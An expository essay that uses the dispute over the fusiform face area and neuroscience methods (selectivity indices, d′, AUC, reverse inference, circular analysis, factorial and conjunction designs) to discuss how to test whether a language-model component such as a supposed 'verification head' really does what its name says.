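People with more skill had a stronger response in the right FFA only when they were attending to location. Kanwisher and Yovel argue that the expertise hypothesis should predict the opposite, a correlation when people are trying to recognise the objects. They suggest that the location task leaves experts free to be distracted by the cars. Gauthier and colleagues argue instead that the picture task makes novices examine every object closely too, whereas the location task shows what experts do automatically. Both explanations fit the data. The correlations come from only 12 people, split between the two groups, so their exact sizes mean little.

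In 2000, Tarr and Gauthier nevertheless suggested that FFA should stand for "flexible fusiform area". They proposed that different parts of the visual cortex carry out different kinds of processing, and that people learn through experience which kind each category needs. On this view, the FFA processes any category whose members a person has learned to identify specifically, such as faces by person or cars by model.

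Grill-Spector, Knouf and Kanwisher (2004), in *The fusiform face area subserves face perception, not generic within-category identification*, tested the link between the FFA and recognition more directly by comparing its activity on each trial with whether the person succeeded. If car experts use the FFA to identify cars, it should be more active when they identify a car correctly than when they get it wrong. For faces, FFA activity correlated with success at both detection and identification. For most other objects, including cars seen by car experts, successful identification correlated with activity in other visual areas.

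This is better evidence than a difference in average activity, because it concerns the operation that the expertise hypothesis attributes to the area. But it is still a correlation, and the area could contribute to recognising cars too weakly to be detected this way.

### Spillover from neighbouring tissue

Because a voxel pools the activity of everything inside it, a region can appear to respond to something that only its neighbour responds to. Several studies had found that the FFA responds strongly to headless bodies, which seemed to count against the face-specificity hypothesis. Schwarzlose and colleagues repeated the test in 2005 with voxels of about 4 cubic millimetres instead of the usual 36, and could distinguish two adjacent regions, one selective for faces and the other for bodies. Kanwisher and Yovel conclude that the FFA's apparent response to bodies came from mixing the activity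 of these two regions.

Mixing could also explain the response to cars. High-resolution imaging was the obvious way to test this, but the early results were confusing. *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition*, a 2013 review, describes a 2006 high-resolution study that seemed to show that the FFA contains patches selective for things other than faces. The researchers later retracted part of that study.

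McGugin, Gatenby and colleagues (2012), in *High-resolution imaging of expertise reveals reliable object selectivity*, tested people who varied in their knowledge of cars. The FFA responded to cars even at high resolution, and it responded more strongly in people who were better at recognising them. Within the surrounding part of the fusiform gyrus, the effect of expertise was confined to about 200 square millimetres on the right and 50 on the left, centred on the point where selectivity for faces was highest. If the response had spilled over from a neighbouring region, we would expect it to be strongest towards the edge of the FFA.

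McGugin and colleagues suggest that experience with a category may be enough to explain why face-selective tissue clusters in the fusiform face area. Vanderbilt University's announcement of the results, *Auto experts recognize cars like most people recognize faces* (2012), describes both kinds of recognition as fast and holistic. Kanwisher and Yovel had earlier disputed this comparison, arguing that the behavioural signs of holistic processing are weak or absent for objects of expertise.

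The result makes spillover an unlikely explanation for the response to cars. Attention could still explain it, because a sharper image shows where a response occurs but not why. The image also cannot show whether the same neurons respond to faces and cars. Even a voxel one millimetre across contains many thousands of neurons, so two separate populations could be mixed inside it. Gauthier and colleagues had acknowledged in 2000 that only recordings from single cells could settle this question.

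In 2019, Burns and colleagues published a meta-analysis of the imaging studies using the p-curve, which is the distribution of significant p-values across a set of studies. When an effect is real, very small p-values should be more common than values just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers concluded that the published results support the expertise hypothesis. This makes it harder to dismiss the effect of expertise as a product of chance and selective publication, but a real effect of attention would produce the same kind of p-curve.

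### What the area's weaker responses contain

Comparing average responses can miss information in the pattern across voxels. In 2001, Haxby and colleagues showed that they could use the pattern of activity across the visual cortex to tell which category of object a person was viewing. This worked even when they left out the voxels that responded most strongly to that category. They argued that faces and objects are represented by activity spread over a wide area, and that the FFA's weak responses to objects might help represent those objects.

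If so, "face area" would be a misleading name even though faces produce the largest response. Kanwisher and Yovel cite two studies, one of people and one of monkeys, in which patterns inside face-selective regions did not distinguish between different kinds of non-face object. They add that even if the patterns did contain this information, the brain might not use it to recognise objects. Linear probes of language models have the same limitation, because they can detect information that the model doesn't use. By 2005, Haxby and colleagues had accepted that face-selective regions are poorly suited to classifying other objects.

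### Stimulation and brain damage

Interventions can show whether a region matters for perception. Some people with epilepsy have electrodes placed on the surface of the brain before surgery, through which researchers can stimulate it directly. Kanwisher and Yovel cite two studies in which stimulating face-selective sites made patients briefly unable to identify faces. In 2012, Parvizi and colleagues stimulated two face-selective sites in one patient's fusiform gyrus, which severely distorted the patient's perception of real faces.

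These are good reasons to believe the area contributes to seeing faces, but the expertise hypothesis also predicts that it does. To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers would have to stimulate the FFA of, say, a car expert who is trying to identify cars.

Brain damage provides a second kind of test. People with prosopagnosia have severe difficulty recognising faces, either after an injury or throughout their lives. In patients with injuries, the critical damage is very close to the FFA. Many of these patients also have trouble with objects, as expected, because injuries are usually much larger than one functional area. Kanwisher and Yovel emphasise the few patients who can no longer recognise faces but seem to recognise other objects normally. Another patient, CK, has the reverse problem. He recognises faces normally but can no longer tell apart the toy soldiers he used to collect. This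 double dissociation (two patients, each with an ability that the other has lost) suggests that expertise with toy soldiers and expertise with faces depend on different mechanisms.

Tarr and Gauthier disagreed with both parts of this argument. They suggested that CK has kept his holistic processing but lost the ability to start learning a new category, which requires attention to parts. They also pointed to an experiment in which two people with prosopagnosia recognised objects and greebles about as well as other people but took much longer. The two had trouble with any set of similar-looking things when the researchers made them spend the same time on every category.

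This made learning a useful test, because a person who lacks the mechanism for expertise should have difficulty becoming an expert on anything. Duchaine and colleagues reported in 2004 that a man with lifelong prosopagnosia learned greebles normally. In 2014, Rezlescu and colleagues trained two people with prosopagnosia caused by brain damage. Both learned greebles normally and met several of the speed criteria that advocates of the expertise hypothesis use to identify experts. Both did very badly in an equivalent training programme with faces.

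The comparison is unusually informative because the training was the same and only the stimuli differed. It shows that people can become good at recognising greebles without the mechanism that the two patients had lost. People with undamaged brains might still learn greebles differently, using the FFA because it is available to them. But if greeble expertise doesn't need the mechanism for recognising faces, greebles are poor evidence that the mechanism is for expertise.

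### Cells that respond to faces

Some of the strongest evidence for selectivity comes from macaques, which also have face-selective patches of cortex. Tsao and colleagues used fMRI to find these patches and then recorded from the cells inside them. Kanwisher and Yovel report that 97% of the cells that responded to images were selective for faces, and most responded to almost nothing else. They think this suggests that the human FFA's weak responses to objects come largely from surrounding tissue.

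However many objects researchers test, a cell might respond more strongly to one they haven't tested, such as an armadillo, to use Kanwisher and Yovel's example. To reduce this risk, Földiák and colleagues tested cells on more than 1,000 natural images. For some cells, the 70 images that produced the strongest responses all contained faces, and every other image produced less than a fifth of the maximum response.

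Tarr and Gauthier answered that cells that prefer faces need not be doing anything unique to faces. When monkeys learn to recognise new objects, some of their cells develop similar preferences for those objects. Elsewhere in the visual cortex, cells respond to lines at particular angles. Researchers don't conclude that the cells for vertical lines have a function of their own, because neighbouring cells do the same thing for lines at other angles. Cells for faces and cells for cars might likewise perform the same operation on different inputs.

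Vinken and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2023 by measuring how cells in and around the macaque face patches respond to hundreds of images without faces. The cells responded more weakly to these images than to faces, but their responses varied consistently from one object to another. The researchers could predict how selective a cell was for faces from its responses to these objects alone. Simple properties such as colour and roundness did not explain the relationship. Features from artificial neural networks trained to recognise objects in general explained it better than features from networks trained to classify faces.

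The simplest explanation is that each cell responds to a combination of visual features found in many images. If faces have more of those features than anything else, the cell will look like a face detector in an experiment that uses only faces and a few controls. This is evidence against a face-specific code, but it doesn't support the expertise hypothesis in particular, because it doesn't depend on the monkeys being experts in anything.

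### Results that separated the accounts

Neither side has won the argument, and in 2023 Liu and colleagues still described face-specificity and expertise as opposing views. Wong and Wong (2014), in *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research*, cite increased FFA selectivity in experts on cars, birds, chess and Digimon cartoon characters. They also insist that advocates of the expertise hypothesis never thought face-selective areas were the only ones that matter. Expert readers of music, for example, use a wide network that includes auditory and motor regions.

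One reason the dispute has lasted so long is that each side could explain many of the other's best results.

| Result | Explanation if the area is for faces | Explanation if the area is for expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Faces produce the largest response | Faces are the area's proper input | People have more practice with faces than with anything else |
| Greebles activate the area after training | Greebles look like faces | Training made people experts |
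| Other trained objects do not activate it | Objects are not faces | The training was too short or of the wrong kind |
| Cars activate it more in car experts | Experts pay more attention to cars | Experts identify cars automatically |
| Stimulating the area disrupts face perception | The area is necessary for faces | The area is necessary for every category of expertise |
| Monkey cells respond almost only to faces | The cells are specialised for faces | Monkeys have far more experience with faces than with the other images |

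Researchers had not agreed in advance how closely an object must resemble a face to count as one, or how many hours of training make someone an expert. Defenders of either hypothesis could therefore reinterpret an unwelcome result by redefining their terms, just as a defender of the "verification head" could.

The more decisive experiments compared conditions for which the explanations predicted different results. The comparison with matched houses counted against the idea that the area responds to any difficult discrimination. Imaging with smaller voxels showed that the response to bodies was an artefact of coarse resolution, but the response to cars remained. People with prosopagnosia learned to recognise greebles, so this kind of expertise can develop without normal face recognition. These results do not consistently favour either hypothesis, partly because they concern different claims.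 For example, the area can respond more to cars in car experts without being necessary for recognising cars.

There is strong evidence that the FFA is specialised for faces, in the sense that it responds mainly to faces and face perception depends on it, even if it also responds a little to other things. But showing that faces produce the largest response can't establish that the area computes something only faces need, because that is a claim about what it does with its inputs. Kanwisher and Yovel themselves treat the area's computations as a separate question. The studies they review found that it responds to the parts of a face, the spacing between them and the outline of the head, but houses and cars also have parts, spacing and outlines.

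## Measuring selectivity

Selectivity is how much more a component responds to one class of inputs than to stated comparison classes. One measure is the ratio of the two responses, which is three to one for the FFA's responses to faces and houses. Researchers who study neural networks use several other measures, and a component can be selective by one measure but not by another.

Every measure of selectivity requires a single number for the component's response to each input. For a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature, that number is its activation. For an attention head, the researcher has to choose a quantity, such as the share of the head's attention that goes to earlier copies of the current token.

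### Three measures

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted the class selectivity index from neuroscience. If m₁ is the mean response to the class that produces the strongest response, and m₂ is the mean response to all the other classes, then

index = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

The index is 0 if the two means are equal and 1 if the component responds only to one class. At an index of 1/3, the mean response to the preferred class is twice that to the other class, and at 1/2 it is three times. If the component is already named for a class, a researcher can let m₁ be the mean for that class. The index is then negative if the comparison class produces the stronger response.

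The index is easy to calculate and suits responses that can't fall below zero, such as attention weights. It doesn't work when responses can be negative. For example, means of 0.3 and −0.2 give an index of 5. It also doesn't measure how strong the responses are, since means of 0.003 and 0.001 give the same index as 0.6 and 0.2. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) points out that a unit could score very high if it were inactive on nearly all inputs and responded weakly to the rest.

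Because the index uses only means, it doesn't show how much the responses vary from one input to the next. The measure d-prime (d′) divides the difference by that variation:

d′ = (m₁ − m₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the responses within each class. Cohen's d is the same except that it gives the larger class more weight when combining the two variances. The two measures agree when both classes have the same number of inputs. Suppose the mean responses are 0.60 and 0.20. If both standard deviations are 0.10, d′ is 4 and the two sets of responses hardly overlap. If both are 0.25, d′ is 1.6 and they overlap a good deal, although the index is 0.50 in both cases. These measures help compare components whose responses have different scales, and some researchers rank sparse autoencoder features by Cohen's d.

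Means and standard deviations are less informative when a component is silent on most inputs and responds very strongly to a few, as many sparse autoencoder features do. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) depends only on the order of the responses. The curve shows, for every possible threshold, what share of each class produces a response above it. The area under it is the probability that a random input from the named class produces a stronger response than a random comparison input, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. If the responses in both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

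AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A d′ of 1 therefore corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76.

Ties can make the AUC look low for a feature that rarely fires. If a feature fires on 20% of texts that involve checking and on no others, its index is 1 but its AUC is only 0.6. Both numbers are correct, because a text certainly involves checking if the feature fires on it, but the feature not firing is only weak evidence that the text doesn't.

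Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, applied four measures to an image network that could recognise both faces and objects. With a cut-off of 0.3, the index classified up to 20% of the units in a layer as face-selective. A d′ cut-off of 0.65 and two significance tests each classified at most 3%. But when the researchers scored whole kernels, groups of units that apply the same filter to different parts of the image, d′ classified the most as face-selective, up to 35%.

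Lado and Dobs also ranked the kernels by the effect of disabling each one. None of the four measures reproduced this ranking well. The index came closest, with an absolute correlation of 0.29. But when they used each measure to choose 96 kernels, a classifier could identify individual faces about equally well from any of the four sets. The choice of measure therefore affects how many components count as selective and which ones rank highest, even if the selected groups contain similar information.

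### What the component is compared with

The comparison class can matter more than the formula. In an invented example, a researcher measures how much of a head's attention goes to earlier copies of the current token. The head averages 0.60 on texts in which a model checks an answer and 0.20 on stories, so its index is (0.60 − 0.20)/(0.60 + 0.20) = 0.50. The head appears to specialise in checking.

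The researcher then tests the head on delivery notes and invoices that repeat a number but give the model nothing to check. The head averages 0.58 on these texts, so its index for checking compared with them is 0.02/1.18, or about 0.02. Checking an answer differs from reading a story in many ways, including that the same number is likely to appear twice. When both classes contain repeated numbers, checking makes almost no difference to the head's average.

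Mixing the comparison texts together would hide this. If 95% of them were stories and 5% were delivery notes, their average would be about 0.22 and the index would be 0.47, close to the original score. Morcos and colleagues' version of the index has this weakness because it averages over all the other classes. In a dataset with 1,000 classes, a unit that responded equally to two of them and to nothing else would have an index of 0.998. Reporting a score for each comparison class and highlighting the lowest is better, because the class with the lowest score gives the most reason to doubt the component's name.

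The named class can also contain different kinds of cases. The head's average of 0.60 on checking could come from 0.90 on the two-thirds of texts that contain a matching number and zero on the third that require the model to recompute the answer. The average would not show that the head takes no part in the second kind of checking.

### Selectivity of a probe

Papers about probes use the word "selectivity" in a different sense. A probe may predict a property from a model's vectors because the vectors encode it, or because the probe has learned the answers from its training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to distinguish the two cases.

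They trained probes to label each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. They then created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Knowledge of grammar is no help with random labels, so a probe can only memorise them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

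"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" measured selectivity on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real part-of-speech labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more complex probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Although the two probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, the complex probe's result is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because that probe could learn random labels nearly as well. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Accuracy was slightly higher for ELMo's first layer than for its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher for the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

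This kind of selectivity describes a probe and the vectors it takes as input. High selectivity is evidence that the vectors contain information about a property. It doesn't show that any component responds more to that property than to others, so it isn't enough on its own to justify a name such as "verification head".

The control task can also give misleading results. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. The probe got 74.48% of the random labels right, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success with random labels must come entirely from the probe. For example, vectors that make words easy to identify would help any probe memorise a label for each word.

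Researchers can design a control to test a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching with a vector from a model's chain of thought will succeed. Vectors from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could predict success well from position alone. One control shuffles the success labels among vectors from the same position, so that position gives the real probes no advantage over the control probes. The real probes still had a higher AUC, by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

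### Inferring the task from the response

A selectivity score measures how a component responds when the researcher already knows which task the model is performing. A developer who monitors "verification heads" has to infer the task from the heads' responses.

Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls this reverse inference. Neuroscientists often noticed activity in a brain region, recalled that other studies had linked the region to some mental process, and concluded that the process was taking place. The argument is logically invalid unless nothing else activates the region. It can still provide some evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much:

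P(checking | fires) = P(fires | checking) · P(checking) / P(fires)

The probability that the head fires, P(fires), includes the times when it fires on other text:

P(fires) = P(fires | checking) · P(checking) + P(fires | other) · P(other)

Suppose 1% of passages involve checking, and a head fires on 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 passages, 100 involve checking, and the head fires on 90 of them. It also fires on 495 of the other 9,900. So only 90 of the 585 passages it fires on, about 15%, involve checking.

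This would happen even though the head is 18 times as likely to fire on a passage that involves checking as on one that doesn't. That ratio is called the Bayes factor, and by a convention Poldrack cites, anything above 10 is strong evidence. But checking is rare, so even a low rate of firing on other passages accounts for most of the firings. For half of the firings to be on passages that involve checking, the head could fire on no more than about 0.9% of the other passages.

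The probability also depends on which texts the researcher uses. If half the passages involved checking, as they might in a collection of arithmetic puzzles, the same firing rates would give a probability of about 95%. A researcher who studied the head only on those puzzles could reasonably conclude that its activity indicates checking, but that would be wrong most of the time the head is active in ordinary text.

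Poldrack estimated how strongly activity in Broca's area supports the common reverse inference that a task involves language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons from brain imaging, the area was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8%). Someone who thought a task was 50% likely to involve language should raise that estimate to 69% on seeing the area active. The Bayes factor is 2.3, which is weak evidence.

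The Bayes factor depended on the size of the region. It was 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide and 1.7 for a cube 40 mm wide. The main analysis used a 20 mm cube. Poldrack also warns that the database sorted experiments into broad categories such as "language" and "attention", so it could not support conclusions about more specific processes.

### Choosing and scoring on the same data

Researchers often search a model for the components with the highest scores and then report those scores. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 units on 20 inputs from each of two classes, and every unit has the same true average response to both. Random variation alone would typically give the top unit a d′ of about 1.3, but its score would probably fall towards zero on fresh inputs.

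Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, examined this problem in brain imaging, where researchers select voxels instead of units. They use the term "double dipping" for selecting and testing voxels on the same data. Of 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 57 did this in at least one analysis. The distortion may often be small, and a paper's main claim may not depend on it, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that all 57 papers were wrong.

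But the distortion can also be very large. The researchers selected voxels whose responses differed between conditions, then trained a classifier on half the scans and tested it on the other half. The test was biased because they had used both halves to select the voxels. The classifier seemed to identify both the kind of object a person was seeing and the task they were doing with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well when the researchers replaced the scans with random numbers. After they corrected the selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance, which was 50%. On the real scans, it fell to about 75% for the kind of object and to chance for the task.

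A second simulation shows that strict significance tests don't solve the problem. The researchers simulated a region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C or D. They selected voxels that responded more to A than to D, correcting for the number of tests, and then compared A with B in those voxels. The selection favoured voxels in which random noise had raised the response to A, so the region appeared to respond significantly more to A than to B in 20 out of 100 simulations. A valid test would show a significant difference in about five.

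The remedy is to select components on one set of inputs and score them on another, as Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun did with the fusiform face area. New inputs for a language model are easy to generate, but they should differ in more than the numbers or names in a fixed template, because a component may be responding to the template.

Even a fair test will produce false positives if a researcher repeats it often enough. The CountDown model has 576 heads. If none of them had any preference, about 29 would pass a test at the usual 0.05 threshold. With 100,000 sparse autoencoder features, about 100 would pass at 0.001. A researcher can correct for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. A less strict method is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the components that pass.

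### Significant but small differences

A very low p-value can make a small difference look important. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. They took a model that processes video, sound and text, assigned its units to positions on a flat sheet, and trained it so that neighbouring units would respond alike, as neighbouring neurons in the cortex tend to do. They then used localizers from brain imaging to look for groups of selective units.

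Three of these localizers were for cognitive networks. The "multiple demand" network is active when people do many kinds of difficult tasks, and the "theory of mind" network is active when they think about what others believe. The last column of the table gives d′ converted to an AUC, assuming the usual formula for d′ and normally distributed responses.

| Network | Comparison | d′ | t | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
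| Language | Sentences or lists of non-words | 1.39 | 28.1 | 0.84 |
| Multiple demand | Arithmetic problems or questions about a story | 0.54 | 34.9 | 0.65 |
| Theory of mind | Questions about false beliefs or about outdated photographs | 0.15 | 25.4 | 0.54 |

All three differences are highly significant (p < 0.001), but the theory of mind units barely distinguish between their two kinds of question. The t statistic measures how consistent a difference is across the roughly 600 units in each network, so a tiny difference that most units share can produce a large t. The multiple demand network has a higher t than the language network, despite a d′ less than half as large. The t values may also exaggerate the evidence, because training made neighbouring units respond alike, so they are not independent.

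These d′ values don't show that the model is nine times as selective for language as for theory of mind, because the language comparison is much looser. Sentences differ from lists of non-words in meaning, grammar and familiarity, and any of these could produce a large d′. The two kinds of theory of mind question require similar reasoning about something that is out of date, and they differ mainly in whether it is a belief or a photograph. A small difference between them can therefore be more informative about a component's function than a large difference between sentences and non-words.

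The model's visual regions had low scores too, from 0.36 for faces to 0.14 for objects. Here the researchers selected units on some runs of the experiment and scored them on others, so double dipping does not explain the differences. The units still mattered despite their modest d′. When AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed the most face-selective 10% of units in the vision part of the model, it almost lost its ability to identify faces, while its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects was largely unaffected.

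### Whether selective units matter

Earlier research on image classifiers found little connection between a unit's selectivity and its importance. Morcos and colleagues ablated one unit at a time and measured how much worse the network performed. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity index and the drop in performance was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the correlation was −0.428, meaning that more selective units tended to matter less. The early layers produced most of this negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship.

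Leavitt and Morcos point out that, even without redundant units, this method tests only what a trained network relies on, not whether it needed to develop selective units in the first place.

They therefore changed the training, adding a term that rewarded or penalised a high average index. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs, reducing the average from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. On CIFAR-10, they could reduce it by a factor of about 20 and lose only two percentage points of accuracy. Training networks to be more selective lowered their accuracy, to about 25% on Tiny ImageNet at a high setting. The penalty made even the most selective combinations of units less selective, so it had not merely moved the selectivity from single units to combinations.

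This is strong evidence that an image classifier can work well without highly selective units. But a network that does develop such units may still depend on them, so removing them could hurt its performance.

The measure of damage also matters, because a network can get worse at one category while its overall performance improves. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) examined selective units whose removal had improved a network's overall performance. Removing them made the network slightly worse at the category each unit preferred and better at the others.

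Studies that remove selective units together, or that measure the relevant ability, have found clearer effects. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, disabled units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, and found that removing each group impaired recognition in a different way. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites a 2019 study in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones. *The LLM Language Network* reports that ablating a small set of language-selective units in large language models harms performance on language tests much more than ablating random units. Selectivity is therefore a reasonable way to choose units to ablate, but it is a poor substitute for the ablation experiment.

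Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, tested whether selective units in artificial networks behave like the brain regions with the same label. They applied a standard brain-imaging localizer to 35 models and found category-selective units in all the trained ones. They then showed 515 images to the models and compared these units' responses with those of nine category-selective regions in people. A region's average responses had a median correlation of 0.71 between people, but no model's units matched people that closely (median 0.56). For patterns of response within a region, the corresponding figures were 0.47 and 0.21. The selective units were also neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the brain's responses. The study did not test whether the models need those units to recognise images.

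Comparing responses to individual images revealed differences that category averages can hide. AlKhamissi and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.88 between their model's face region and the human FFA, based on average responses to ten categories. In Dipani and Ratan Murty's data, the human FFA responded about equally to human and animal faces, but the models' face-selective units did not. The models' scene-selective units also failed to reproduce a human scene region's weaker response to scenes that contain people. The same localizer had identified the units and the brain regions, yet they responded differently to images within the category it was meant to detect.

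## Choosing inputs that separate the task from what accompanies it

A component that seems to respond to checking may instead respond to repeated numbers, words such as "correct" or difficult questions. Neuroscientists faced the same problem in early brain imaging and developed several ways of choosing stimuli to deal with it. Most of their designs also work for language models, with some changes to suit how these models read text.

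### Subtraction

The oldest design is subtraction, which F. C. Donders used in experiments on reaction times. Phillips (2021), in *Experimental Design*, gives an example in which people press a button whenever a light comes on, and then press it only when the light is green. The extra time the second task takes should be the time needed to recognise the colour. Early brain-imaging studies applied the same method to brain activity. They compared a task that included some mental process with one that lacked it, and attributed the difference in activity to that process.

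It is hard to find a control task that differs only in the process of interest. Moessnang's *Experimental design* uses face recognition as an example. Pictures of the Queen and a burger differ in much more than whether there is a face to recognise. A researcher could instead show the Queen in both tasks, asking for her name in one and her gender in the other. But people may recognise her in both, and subtracting one task's measurements from the other's would then remove the process the researcher wanted to find.

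A control prompt for a language model can fail in the same way. If a researcher asks the model to summarise a solution instead of checking it, the model may still detect that 5 + 8 is not 16, because an error affects what is likely to come next in the text.

Subtraction also assumes pure insertion, meaning that adding a process to a task leaves all the other processes unchanged. Friston, Price and colleagues argued in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996) that this assumption is false for the brain. Suppose a region is more active when people name objects than when they only look at them. The region might retrieve names, or it might recognise objects and be more active when people need a name. Subtraction can't distinguish these possibilities. In *Modules and brain mapping* (2011), Friston and Price described attributing the extra activity to the added process as "our first misconception".

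Pure insertion is just as doubtful in language models. A head's attention weights at each position add up to 1, so attending to the words "check the total" leaves less attention for the rest of the text. Later layers then receive different vectors, so a head's output may change when a prompt includes an instruction to check, even if that head does none of the checking.

### Factorial designs

*The trouble with cognitive subtraction* recommends factorial designs, which vary two or more factors and test every combination. As Moessnang describes the experiment, people saw objects (O) or non-objects (N), and either named something or just said "yes". The average activity in the four conditions gives three results:

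effect of naming = (O_name + N_name) − (O_yes + N_yes)

effect of objects = (O_name + O_yes) − (N_name + N_yes)

interaction = (O_name − O_yes) − (N_name − N_yes)

The effects of naming and of objects are called main effects because each is measured across both levels of the other factor. The interaction is how much more difference naming makes with objects than with non-objects. It should be zero if pure insertion holds.

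In the inferotemporal cortex, a visual region in the temporal lobe, the effect of retrieving a name depended on whether people saw objects or non-objects. Retrieving a name greatly changed the region's response to objects, but it did not activate the region by itself, and with non-objects activity fell. A subtraction that used only objects would have made this look like a naming area, while one that used only non-objects would have suggested the opposite.

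Friston (1998), in *Imaging neuroscience*, considered whether "word-form area" is a good name for a hypothetical visual region that responds more to words than to strings of invented letters. The region might respond to any string of letters, but more strongly when other regions are retrieving the sound of a word. If researchers could switch those other regions off, it might respond equally to words and non-words. Friston argued that "word-form area" would then be too simple a name, even though the region would still be a necessary part of the system for reading words. This is close to the gated account of a model component.

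### A 2×2 design for an answer-checking head

A researcher can test a supposed answer-checking head by varying whether a number matches an earlier one and whether the model has to check anything.

| | Matching number | No matching number |
|---|---|---|
| **Checking** | Check the total in this note. Jar 13: Jane had 5 apples and got 8 more, so she has 13. | Check the total in this note. Jar 27: Jane had 5 apples and got 8 more, so she has 13. |
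| **No checking** | Name the fruit in this note. Jar 13: Jane had 5 apples and got 8 more, so she has 13. | Name the fruit in this note. Jar 27: Jane had 5 apples and got 8 more, so she has 13. |

The jar number has nothing to do with the sum, so a match doesn't indicate whether the total is right. The digits 5 and 8 don't occur in 13, so there is nothing else to match even if the model splits numbers into digits. The instruction has to come first because each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If the instruction came last, the head's response at the final 13 would be the same whether or not the model had to check the total.

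The length of the vector that the head adds at the final number is a better measure of its response than the share of attention that goes to an earlier copy, because the length can be large or small in all four conditions. The share of attention would be zero whenever there is no copy, whatever the head was doing. The following averages are invented to show what each account predicts.

| Account | Match, checking | No match, checking | Match, no checking | No match, no checking |
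|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| General-operation | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Gated | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A comparison between checking texts that contain a match and ordinary texts that contain none uses only the first and last columns. The difference is 0.50 on all three accounts, so this comparison can't distinguish between them, but the full design can. In the full design, each main effect is a difference between averages, and the interaction is the effect of a match during checking minus its effect without checking.

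| Account | Effect of a match | Effect of checking | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| General-operation | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gated | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Researchers should examine the interaction first, because a gated head also produces an effect of checking, and they might call the head task-specific if they looked only at that effect.

Real results will be less tidy. Suppose the four averages, in the same order, are 0.60, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10. A match adds 0.40 during checking and 0.20 otherwise, which gives an interaction of 0.20. But a match also triples the response in both cases, so the interaction would disappear if the researcher compared ratios instead of differences. The pattern in the gated row is safer evidence because a match makes no difference without checking, and this stays true on any scale.

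Each note appears in all four versions, so the researcher can calculate an interaction for every note and test whether the average interaction differs from zero. The notes and instructions should vary widely, because otherwise the head might be responding to the word "check".

The design could miss a gated head that links only numbers that matter to the check, because such a head would not link the jar number. A second set of notes could put the match in the working, as in "5 + 8 = 13, so she has 13". The design also can't distinguish a general matching operation that only checking switches on from a comparison that only checking uses. Adding other tasks that depend on matches, such as finding duplicate invoices, would help, because a head that links numbers in those tasks too isn't specific to checking.

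### Conjunction

A main effect combines several conditions, so it can be large even if only one of them produces it. In *The neural regions sustaining object recognition and naming*, Price, Moore and Humphreys (1996) compared two naming tasks, naming objects and naming the colours of nonsense shapes, with viewing the pictures. A region that responded strongly to naming objects and not at all to naming colours could still show a large main effect of naming.

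Conjunction instead looks for an effect that occurs in every comparison. *Cognitive conjunction* (Price and Friston, 1997) used several pairs of tasks that differed in whether people had to retrieve a name. Four areas, including the left thalamus, were active whether people named words, objects, letters or colours. The controls do not have to be perfect, as long as name retrieval is the only difference that all the pairs share. Price and Friston also argued that conjunction does not depend on pure insertion. But they later explained that the method assumes there is no interaction, so researchers still have to test whether the effect changes from pair to pair.

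To apply this to answer checking, a researcher could create a separate pair of inputs, a check and a control, for each of sums, spellings, historical dates and computer code. A component that contributes to checking in general should respond more to the check than to the control in every pair. A head that only matches numbers should not show this difference when there are no numbers to match.

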